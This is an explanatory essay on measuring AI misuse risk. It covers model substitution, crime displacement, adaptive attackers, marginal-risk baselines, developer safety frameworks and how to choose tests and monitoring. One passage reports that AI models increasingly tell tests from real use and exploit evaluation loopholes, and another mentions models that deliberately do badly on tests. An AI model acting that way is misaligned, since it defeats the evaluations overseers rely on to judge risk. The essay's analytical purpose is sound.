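The estimate that account monitoring would prevent 27 attacks per 1,000 attempts assumes that attackers who run into the monitoring give up. A PAF likewise assumes that nothing else changes when the exposure disappears. This is often close enough to true for heart disease, because lowering a patient's blood pressure doesn't raise their cholesterol. But an attacker who loses one tool may find another or choose a different victim.

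### Switching to another model

Suppose 100 harmful events happen in a year, and 40 of them would not have happened without AI. The population attributable fraction (PAF) for AI is then 40%. Attackers used one developer's model in 20 of the 40. If the developer withdraws that model and 80% of those attackers switch to an equally good one, 16 of the 20 events still happen, so the withdrawal prevents only 4.

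More generally,

events prevented = C × (1 − s × q),

where C is the number of events the model caused, s is the share of attackers who switch, and q is the share of the original events that would still occur with the replacement. In the example, q is 1. If the replacement were only half as useful, q would be 0.5 and the withdrawal would prevent 12 events.

If a second developer's model caused the other 20 events, withdrawing that model alone would also prevent only 4. Withdrawing both would prevent all 40, provided there were no third model to switch to. Each developer could truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would achieve little. (Capabilities that could replace each other had the same problem in the previous section.)

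The most obvious replacement is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months.

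With lags this short, withdrawing a leading model would mainly delay the harm. Suppose no other model matches the one in the example until an open-weight model does so after six months. The withdrawal would prevent all 10 events in the first half of the year and 2 of the 10 in the second, but only 4 a year after that. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

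How far a model lags in test scores doesn't exactly match how far it lags in usefulness to criminals. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, but users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and build it into automated attack tools. This is why Anterola and colleagues estimated the most harm for a model that anyone could download.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so withdrawing the model after release would avoid almost no harm, however large the attributable burden. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends first comparing such a model with existing tools, since one that only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. It also warns that this comparison does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain the model in ways that weaken its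 safeguards.

Substitution doesn't affect how well a test sorts models. Kimi K3 would still outscore GLM-5.2 even if every criminal switched from one to the other. But the AUC stays the same only because it doesn't measure what attackers would use instead.

### Displacement after crime prevention

Nobody has measured whether 80% of people who misuse a model would switch, but criminologists have studied similar switching, which they call displacement, for decades. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit and found that displacement was the exception. When it did occur, it usually cancelled only part of the gain. Sometimes crime also fell in places the measure had not covered, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

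A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found some sign of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and some diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. The comparison is shaky because researchers may have looked for diffusion mainly where they expected to find it. Still, neither review supports the common belief that crime simply moves elsewhere.

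Most of this evidence concerns crime moving from place to place. Only one study in CREST's review found a change of target. After a scheme to mark property in homes, home burglaries fell but business burglaries rose. New security measures at the port of Rotterdam changed who committed the crime, as port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. CREST notes that researchers know much less about changes of target, method and perpetrator, which matter greatly for terrorism. They also matter for AI misuse, since switching models is a change of method and can take only a few minutes.

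A closer precedent is the market for "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest, taking half of all working booters offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites came back, with a median delay of one day. The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and such attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide. But the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures five months later had little impact.

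Even if attacks fell by that much for the full six weeks, the first wave prevented only about 2% to 5% of a year's attacks. Many booter users are thought to be teenagers, who should be easier to discourage than a criminal gang. A cheaper measure may have worked for longer. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier campaign in which British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

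The booter case suggests that displacement can be nearly complete within weeks when a service is cheap and has many competitors. AI help with scam messages fits those conditions fairly well, but a task that only one model can do does not, at least until other models can do it too.

### Attackers respond to defences

Attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack. Airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s to stop hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies likewise led to fewer sieges and more assassinations.

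CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review of five such studies. Airport security prevented about six hijackings per period but was followed by about seven more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the studies covered much the same years, so the five provide less evidence than independent studies would. Counting attacks also gives a hijacked airliner and an assassination equal weight. But an analyst could have correctly calculated how many hijackings were due to unscreened passengers and still badly overestimated how much screening would reduce terrorism.

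After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set priorities using the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). The formula for expected harm from AI misuse is nearly the same, but it uses the number of attempts instead of the probability of an attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the three terms may be correlated. Multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer if, for example, the most likely targets are also the most vulnerable. His deeper objection is that attackers adapt, so a defender cannot treat the probability of an attack as a fixed number.

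Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker picks the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen. Similarly, if a developer announced which capabilities it guarded most closely, misuse could move to other capabilities, and the original ranking would look mistaken when compared with the records.

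A second example shows how this can waste resources. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or divide the protection, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and tries A if it wouldn't, protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the protection saves 576,000. Dividing it is therefore better, even though B's higher chance of success makes protecting only against B seem best.

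The attacker's research also raises the overall chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although neither plan has become easier to carry out. AI could increase harm in the same way, by helping attackers choose between plans. A test that gives a model a fixed task, such as breaking into a particular network, would miss this kind of help.

Brown and Cox's third example is about records of past attacks.

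| Successful attacks (invented data) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If better defences push everyone towards B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles. Skill is a confounder here, as it was for access to AI, but adjusting for it in the estimate from past attacks would not be enough, because the defender also has to predict who will switch.

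Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that toy examples do not prove that Brown and Cox's own methods would work on real terrorism. He added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have.

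They are right on both points, but invented examples can't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence is suitable in principle. That seems reasonable if analysts re-estimate all three whenever the defences change. They go wrong if they assume that improving one defence won't change the number and type of attacks.

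Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing a defence. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In their example, protecting only against plan B could leave 342,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. Dividing the protection between the two plans never leaves more than 144,000. Two-level models are difficult to apply to AI misuse because they require a list of the attacker's options and goals, and new AI models keep adding options.

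Adaptation can also lower the AUC. A heart-disease score works just as well after doctors publish it, because patients do not change their blood pressure to avoid detection. But if a developer published the signs it uses to tell criminals from ordinary users, criminals would change their behaviour and the AUC would fall. AI models may also respond to being tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that they increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

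Ezell had also pointed to a military system for predicting political crises, meant to be 80% accurate. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation that found a naive model could nearly meet this standard, mostly by predicting that each country would stay as it was. Such a model sorts violent countries from peaceful ones quite well, but misses every new conflict.

### Defenders use the same capabilities

Removing a capability also takes it away from defenders. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe how Google's Big Sleep project used an AI agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. A criminal could have used the same skill to attack the software instead of repairing it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that anyone will fully restrict such capabilities, because defenders have so much to gain from them.

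Suppose AI causes 40 of the year's 100 harmful events but also prevents 25 others. Without AI there would be 60 + 25 = 85 events, so the net population attributable fraction (PAF) is 15%. If AI prevented 50 events instead, there would be 110 without it, and the net PAF would be −10%. In both cases AI still causes 40 harmful events, which the net PAF doesn't show.

The gross 40% and the net 15% correspond to different interventions. Removing the capability from everyone would prevent 15 events. Giving it only to trusted defenders could in theory prevent all 40 while keeping the benefit, although open-weight models make that restriction hard to maintain. The net figure is also much harder to estimate, because an attack that never happened has no victim to report it. Tests of attacking skill don't measure how much a model helps defenders, so neither its score nor its rank shows whether attackers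 or defenders will gain more.

### Harms that have never happened

A harm that has never happened has no empirical PAF, because the formula would divide by zero observed cases. The absence of biological attacks so far is also very weak evidence for or against experts' forecasts of them.

Suppose the annual probability of an event is p and each year is independent. The chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p at the usual 95% confidence level, this chance has to be below 5%, which requires

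n ≈ 3 / p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It would take about 200 event-free years to rule out an annual risk of 1.5%, the figure biologists gave for a large human-caused epidemic under one condition, and about 1,000 to rule out 0.3%.

ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the annual risk had been 1.5% since then, there would still have been a 94% chance of no event. At 0.3%, the chance would have been 99%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely four years ago should now favour the lower one by about 51 to 49. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, so even 200 years without an event would be reassuring only if AI had stopped improving.

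Records can also mislead when events have occurred but vary enormously in size. If 100 attacks cost $1 million each and AI caused 40 of them, the PAF for losses is 40%. One more attack costing $1 billion would raise the PAF to 95% if AI caused it, or lower it to 4% if AI played no part.

Losses that behave like this are heavy-tailed. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

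(m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1.1, the largest 1% of events account for about 66% of all losses in the long run. Yet there is an 82% chance that a record of 20 events contains none from that top 1%. The average loss in such a record will usually be much too low, and under-reporting has nothing to do with it. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the expected harm is infinite unless something limits the largest loss.

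The AUC has the same problem with unobserved harms, because it compares cases with non-cases and an unobserved harm has no cases. It is less sensitive to heavy tails, but only because it counts a $1 billion attack and a $1 million attack as one case each. Researchers can still measure how well a virology test separates strong models from weak ones without an epidemic.

### Comparing each model with the last

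Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and warns that with a post-AI baseline each new model can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

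Suppose that each new model raises the annual harm by 10% compared with the model before it, starting from 100 events without AI.

| New models released | Events per year | Share due to the newest model's improvement | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 161 | 9% | 38% |
| 10 | 259 | 9% | 61% |

A developer that reported only the third column would give the same reassuring figure every time. If it released a new model every two months, it would reach the tenth in less than two years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and says that developers should not justify open-weight releases by comparing them with their own previous releases.

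Reporting the increase as an absolute number would show part of the problem, because the first model adds 10 events and the tenth adds 24. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute numbers, and also discusses whether a company's baseline should include the models it expects competitors to release. If baselines did include them, each company could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

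Some companies already consider what their competitors have released. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, several safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's framework for considering how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies accept. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, by contrast, refers to a world "without generative AI".

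The companies' reasoning has some merit. If most attackers would switch to a competitor's model, withdrawing one model prevents only 4 events instead of 20, and a post-AI baseline is the right way to measure that effect. But it is the wrong way to measure how much harm AI causes altogether. This becomes a problem when each company uses the effect of withdrawing its own model to show that the model is acceptable, and nobody is responsible for the total harm.

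A fixed baseline prevents the total from disappearing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each kind of harm without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic with time, because banks, software and criminal gangs would have changed even without AI. By 2030, the world of 2022 will be a poor guide to what 2030 would have been like without AI.

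Any PAF also goes out of date quickly because capabilities change. A figure based on a year of records mixes the effects of several generations of models, and may describe none of those on sale at publication. The AUC can also go out of date. Worse, it would stay the same if every model became ten times as helpful to attackers, because the ranking would not change.

### Partial remedies from epidemiology

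Epidemiologists address some of these problems by estimating avoidable harm. They compare current exposure with the level a real measure could achieve, rather than with no exposure at all. Suppose a programme persuades half of the 300 exposed people in the invented population to give up the exposure, and their risk falls from 10% to 1%. There will then be 23.5 cases instead of 37, a reduction of 36% rather than the 73% given by the PAF.

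Suppose also that half of those who give it up take up a substitute with a risk of 5%. There will then be 26.5 cases, and the programme prevents 28%. The same calculation works for attackers who switch to a weaker AI model, if we can estimate how many will switch and how much the weaker model will help them. It can also account for defensive uses by including people whose risk rises when the capability disappears.

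Infectious-disease models also allow one person's risk to depend on what happens to others. If each infected person would infect two others, giving a perfect vaccine to 60% of people reduces that number to 0.8 on average, and the outbreak will die out. Vaccination therefore also protects people who weren't vaccinated, which an ordinary attributable fraction would miss. Similarly, if criminals learn methods from one another or buy the same tools, stopping one group might also prevent attacks by others.

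These models can also represent how a pathogen responds to a defence. Pneumococcal vaccines target only some strains of the bacterium. After countries introduced them, disease from the targeted strains fell sharply, but disease from other strains rose and offset part of the gain. This is the closest parallel in medicine to displacement, although bacteria respond through natural selection. An attacker can study a safeguard before choosing a method, so a model of AI misuse would need the terrorism researchers' two-level approach as well.

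Epidemiology is less useful for harms that have never happened, because its methods depend on counting cases. Even for common harms, those methods require data that hardly anyone collects about AI. Researchers could measure the replacement of pneumococcal strains because laboratories routinely identify the strain that infects a patient. But when an AI company bans a criminal's account, it usually can't see which model the criminal uses next.

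## Which measure should guide which decision?

Developers and governments have to act before anyone collects better data on AI misuse. They must decide whether a particular model needs safeguards, which capabilities to guard against first, which tests to build next, and what to monitor once people are using a model. Each decision requires a different measure, and neither the AUC nor the PAF is enough for any of them.

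### Does this model need safeguards before release?

A developer judging one model needs to know how often a test gives the wrong answer at the cut-off for adding safeguards. The AUC doesn't provide this, because it summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, including ones nobody would use. A test could have a high AUC because it easily separates dangerous models from very weak ones, but still misjudge many models close to the cut-off.

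Suppose a regulator must judge 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Test A catches 3 of the dangerous models and flags 2 harmless ones. Test B catches all 5 but flags 19 harmless ones. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how bad it is relative to missing a dangerous model. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, each false alarm counts as one-twentieth of a correct alarm.

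| | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Net benefit if a miss costs 20 times a false alarm | Net benefit if it costs 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 3 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 3 − 2/20 = 2.9 | 3 − 2/5 = 2.6 |
| Test B | 5 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 5 − 19/20 = 4.05 | 5 − 19/5 = 1.2 |

Test B is better in the first case and test A in the second. The two are equally good when a miss is 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With a single cut-off, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.79 for A and 0.90 for B. Choosing by AUC would therefore favour B regardless of how bad each kind of error is.

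Medical researchers usually write the formula per person. McGeechan, Macaskill and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*, give it as

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, n is the number of people, and pₜ is the probability of disease above which a doctor would treat. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, pₜ is 1/21, or about 5%. If it is 5 times as bad, pₜ is 1/6, or about 17%.

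Calibration matters when a decision depends on a probability cut-off. If a regulator wanted safeguards on any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, but evaluators reported only a third of the true probability, the regulator would miss a model with a 12% chance because it would be reported as 4%.

McGeechan and colleagues also simulated populations with different average risks, keeping the cut-off for treatment at 20%. Adding a moderately strong new predictor raised the c-statistic by 0.04 to 0.05 in all of them. But where the average risk was more than about one and a half to two times the cut-off, the model with the new predictor identified a smaller share of the cases than the model without it. They conclude that the c-statistic does not capture the consequences of using a prediction model.

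The average risk is likely to change quickly for AI. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous and the tests' error rates stayed the same, so would their AUCs. But test B would now be much better even when a miss is only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, with a net benefit of 48 against about 30 for test A.

Nobody knows the error rates of real capability tests, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore errs on the side of false alarms. OpenAI assumes that a model can do at least as much as a test shows, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It runs quick tests first, then checks the results with slower methods, such as outside evaluations and attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. In the example, using test B as the quick test would leave 24 of the 100 models to investigate, including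 all 5 dangerous ones.

OpenAI followed this approach in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models, which was also a response to the Hugging Face incident. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

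OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. The alarm was therefore correct by the company's own standard, but one correct alarm doesn't show how many false ones the same rule would produce. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. A false alarm does much less damage when a flagged model can be released with safeguards than when a rule keeps every flagged model off the market.

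### Withholding a model affects everyone

In medicine, screening people and removing a cause are usually separate. A doctor may screen a patient for high blood pressure and prescribe a pill, while a government may clean the air for a whole city. Withholding an AI model does both. The developer decides whether the model is dangerous, and withholding it keeps it from everyone who would have used it, including criminals, security teams and students.

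A false alarm burdens every honest user, and a miss can harm people who have never used the model. The relative weight of these two errors in the net benefit calculation depends on how many people use the model and how much harm the safeguards would prevent. A model available only to 50 vetted laboratories shouldn't necessarily have the same cut-off as a free public model, even if they get the same test scores.

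Suppose catching a dangerous model saves $200 million, after paying for the safeguards, and unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model cost $10 million. The ratio is 20, so test B is better. If catching the dangerous model saves only $50 million because many attackers would switch to another model, the ratio falls to 5 and test A is better. Neither test has changed, so the regulator needs an estimate of avoidable harm to choose between them.

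To stop developers from choosing the more lenient test for this reason, a regulator could estimate how much harm applying the same rule to all of them would prevent.

### Which capabilities should developers guard against first?

The best measure for choosing which safeguard to fund is the expected harm each would prevent, compared with its cost. Suppose one capability adds $500 million a year in expected harm and another adds $100 million. The only available safeguard for the first would prevent a tenth of its harm, or $50 million a year, while a safeguard for the second would prevent four-fifths, or $80 million. If both safeguards cost the same, a developer who can afford only one should choose the second.

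Companies' frameworks use parts of this calculation. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

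Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. None of the criteria covers how many people would attempt the harm, although this is one of the terms in expected harm. The requirement that a capability be measurable could also keep a serious danger off the main list because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list for further research, which includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

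OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates to 2023. The company still used the existing thresholds when it released Astra in September.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closer to measuring population impact. A model meets its cyberattack threshold if it provides enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", though the wording gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. An example might be a very good hacking model that only vetted security companies can use.

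Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones that could be at least as destructive as COVID-19. The other two concern misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems and AI that greatly accelerates research. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

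Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though there are far more records of cybercrime than of biological attacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version said that sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber capabilities, and it addresses less catastrophic harms through other policies.

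Anthropic also says it can't specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is changing too fast. That may be right, since tests saturate quickly. But outsiders can't estimate a test's error rate until they know what the test is.

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Such a forecast has to be well calibrated, and no ranking of current models could replace it.

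Anthropic has also changed how it treats risk from its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Anthropic must still report the absolute risk from its models. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

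The policy sets no numerical limit on expected harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but without an agreed limit, readers have to decide for themselves whether it is low enough.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a dollar threshold hundreds of times higher. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, uses SB 53's lower figures and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

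The legal definition selects dangers mainly by harm per incident. Ten thousand frauds costing $1 million each would do $10 billion in damage, but none would come near the threshold. A single $2 billion attack would exceed it, even if a 1% annual chance of such an attack makes the expected harm only $20 million a year. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, because other laws deal with fraud. But a government that used the same definition to rank all misuse of AI would ignore some of the most expensive kinds.

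### Ranking three harms in two ways

Investment fraud, ransomware and biological attack come out in opposite orders depending on whether we rank them by recorded losses or by modelled harm.

| Harm | AI-related losses recorded by the FBI, 2025 | Modelled harm added by AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $3.6 billion |
| Ransomware | $0 | $12 billion |
| Biological attack | No recorded cases | 12,000 deaths, or $120 billion at $10 million per death |

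The $3.6 billion is based on the assumptions that criminals used AI in every cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI and that doing so doubled the expected loss. The $12 billion is Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figure for ransomware against large companies if the public had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The 12,000 deaths come from Righetti's scenario, in which AI greatly increases the number of people able to cause an epidemic and developers add no new safeguards.

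Fraud is the only one of the three with recorded losses, but it ranks last by modelled harm, and biological attack moves to first. This ranking assumes a value of $10 million per death, but biological attack would stay first at any value above $1 million.

The order of fraud and ransomware is much less certain. The fraud figure covers only losses that victims reported to the FBI, so the worldwide total could easily be several times larger. Using the lower of Anterola and colleagues' two success rates would reduce the ransomware figure to $1.7 billion. Either change could put fraud ahead of ransomware.

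Whether biological attack ranks first depends on how likely Righetti's scenario is. Someone who gave it a 10% chance, and thought that AI otherwise added no deaths, would expect 1,200 extra deaths a year. At $10 million per death, this is $12 billion a year, the same as for ransomware. With a 1% chance, biological attack would fall to last place.

Neither ranking is enough to decide where to spend money, because neither measures how much harm the spending could prevent. An AI developer may not be able to prevent much fraud if criminals can get similar messages from an open-weight model. A bank might prevent more by delaying suspicious transfers. But the bank can do nothing about epidemics, so the bank and the developer could sensibly choose different priorities even if they agreed on every figure in the table.

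### Which test should come next?

A test is useful for a decision only if its result could change that decision. Its value of information is how much better off the decision-maker can expect to be with the result than without it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Safeguards would cost $10 million and remove all the danger. A proposed test would detect the capability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of models that don't, so its AUC at this cut-off is 0.85.

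If the capability would cause $200 million in harm, the expected harm without safeguards is $20 million. With no test, the developer should pay the $10 million for safeguards. With the test, it would pay for them 17% of the time, so they would cost $1.7 million on average. There would be a 2% chance that the model has the capability and the test misses it, which adds $4 million in expected harm. The total is $5.7 million, so the test is worth $4.3 million before subtracting the cost of running it.

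Now suppose the capability would cause $10 billion in harm. Skipping the safeguards after a reassuring result would leave $200 million in expected harm from missed capabilities, far more than the $10 million the safeguards cost. The developer should therefore add safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. To change the decision, the test would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 120 dangerous models.

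The most harmful capability isn't always the best subject for a new test, even when the test sorts models as well as other tests do. But a test for a catastrophic capability may still be very valuable if it helps a developer choose between levels of safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for protections during development, while its High threshold mainly calls for protections before release.

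Value of information also explains why a saturated test is usually a poor use of money. If testers already know that every leading model will pass, the result can't change any decision. The same is true of a test they know every model will fail, although it might become useful later as a warning.

In cybersecurity, a study of how often criminals get past identity checks and filters could change more decisions than another test of hacking skill on a simulated network. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, access to a model mattered more than its score, and they say their evidence is weakest on how well access restrictions work.

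In biology, uplift trials could supply some of the missing evidence, but they are slow. OpenAI plans to use automated tests that it can repeat for each release, and to check whether those tests are valid with occasional deeper studies. This seems a sensible compromise if the deeper studies happen often enough to keep up with new models.

A government institute that can afford one more test, on either viruses or hacking, should first ask what it would do after each possible result. If it would recommend the same safeguards whatever the result, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

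### What should developers monitor after release?

After a model is released, the useful measure is a rate, such as attempts to make malware per million conversations. As with crashes of automated vehicles, the number of cases can rise while the rate falls.

The number of attempts and their rate are both useful. More attempts may mean more work for investigators. A lower rate could mean that safeguards are discouraging criminals or only that many honest users have joined, so a company that reported only the rate could make a growing problem look smaller. Reporting only the number could make a popular model look worse than a dangerous one that few people use.

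OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and information from regulators and the press. It then checks whether the law requires it to report them. To turn a count of these incidents into a rate, regulators would also need to know how much people used the model and how many conversations the company had checked.

Some harms are hard to assess before a model is released. OpenAI considers many risks of harmful manipulation better suited to monitoring after release. The success of an influence campaign depends on its audience and on how its messages spread, which a test with simulated people can't reproduce well.

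Developers can also use monitoring to check whether their forecasts before release were accurate. If a developer predicted that 1 in 10,000 malicious requests would get past its filters and an audit finds that 1 in 1,000 does, its estimate was ten times too low. It should then reconsider the safeguards on the current model and distrust similar forecasts for the next one. There may never be a biological attack to count, so for that risk the developer would have to monitor attempts to obtain dangerous help and how many succeed.

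### How much evidence should come before safeguards?

People disagree about how much evidence of real harm these decisions require. Lukošiūtė and Swanda used phishing to show how little a test of email writing might reveal about crime, and they want evaluations tied more closely to what attackers do. Ho and Berg have similar doubts about biological tests. Critics like these would give more weight to the number of attackers, the obstacles they face and the damage they do. Their criticism of what the tests measure doesn't imply that developers should wait for victims before adding safeguards.

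The Active Site trial supports some of their doubts. A government that had based its priorities on experts' predictions of the trial's result would have overestimated the immediate danger from novices.

Others hold that developers must guard against catastrophic capabilities before any harm has been recorded. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information, but says that new dangers may require significant safeguards "to reduce the risk of harms that have never been realized". People who take this view would give more weight to modelled harm and to the consequences of missing a dangerous capability. They can also point out that AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than most experts expected.

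The best argument for precaution is that we learn much more about some harms than others by waiting. Fraud produces thousands of complaints a year, which investigators can use to improve their defences, but we learn almost nothing from a year without an epidemic, and the first one could kill 100,000 people. For this reason, OpenAI's criterion that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy makes sense.

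This argument can justify almost anything. An analyst can move a danger to the top of the list by multiplying the assumed number of deaths by ten, and no record exists that could disprove the estimate. Meanwhile, safeguards burden real people, such as biologists whose legitimate questions a filter refuses. Money spent guarding against an unlikely epidemic also can't help people who are losing their savings to fraud.

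Researchers can reduce the disagreement by gathering evidence that doesn't require an attack to occur. They can test whether novices complete laboratory tasks, whether filters stop determined users, and whether people who seek dangerous help have the equipment to use it. The Active Site trial led forecasters to lower their estimates of biological risk, and it harmed no one. Critics of speculative forecasts and supporters of precaution should both want more trials like it.

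They may still disagree about what to do when a trial, like Active Site's, rules out neither zero uplift nor a doubling. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm has good reason to keep the safeguards, while someone who thinks it is only twice as bad might remove them.
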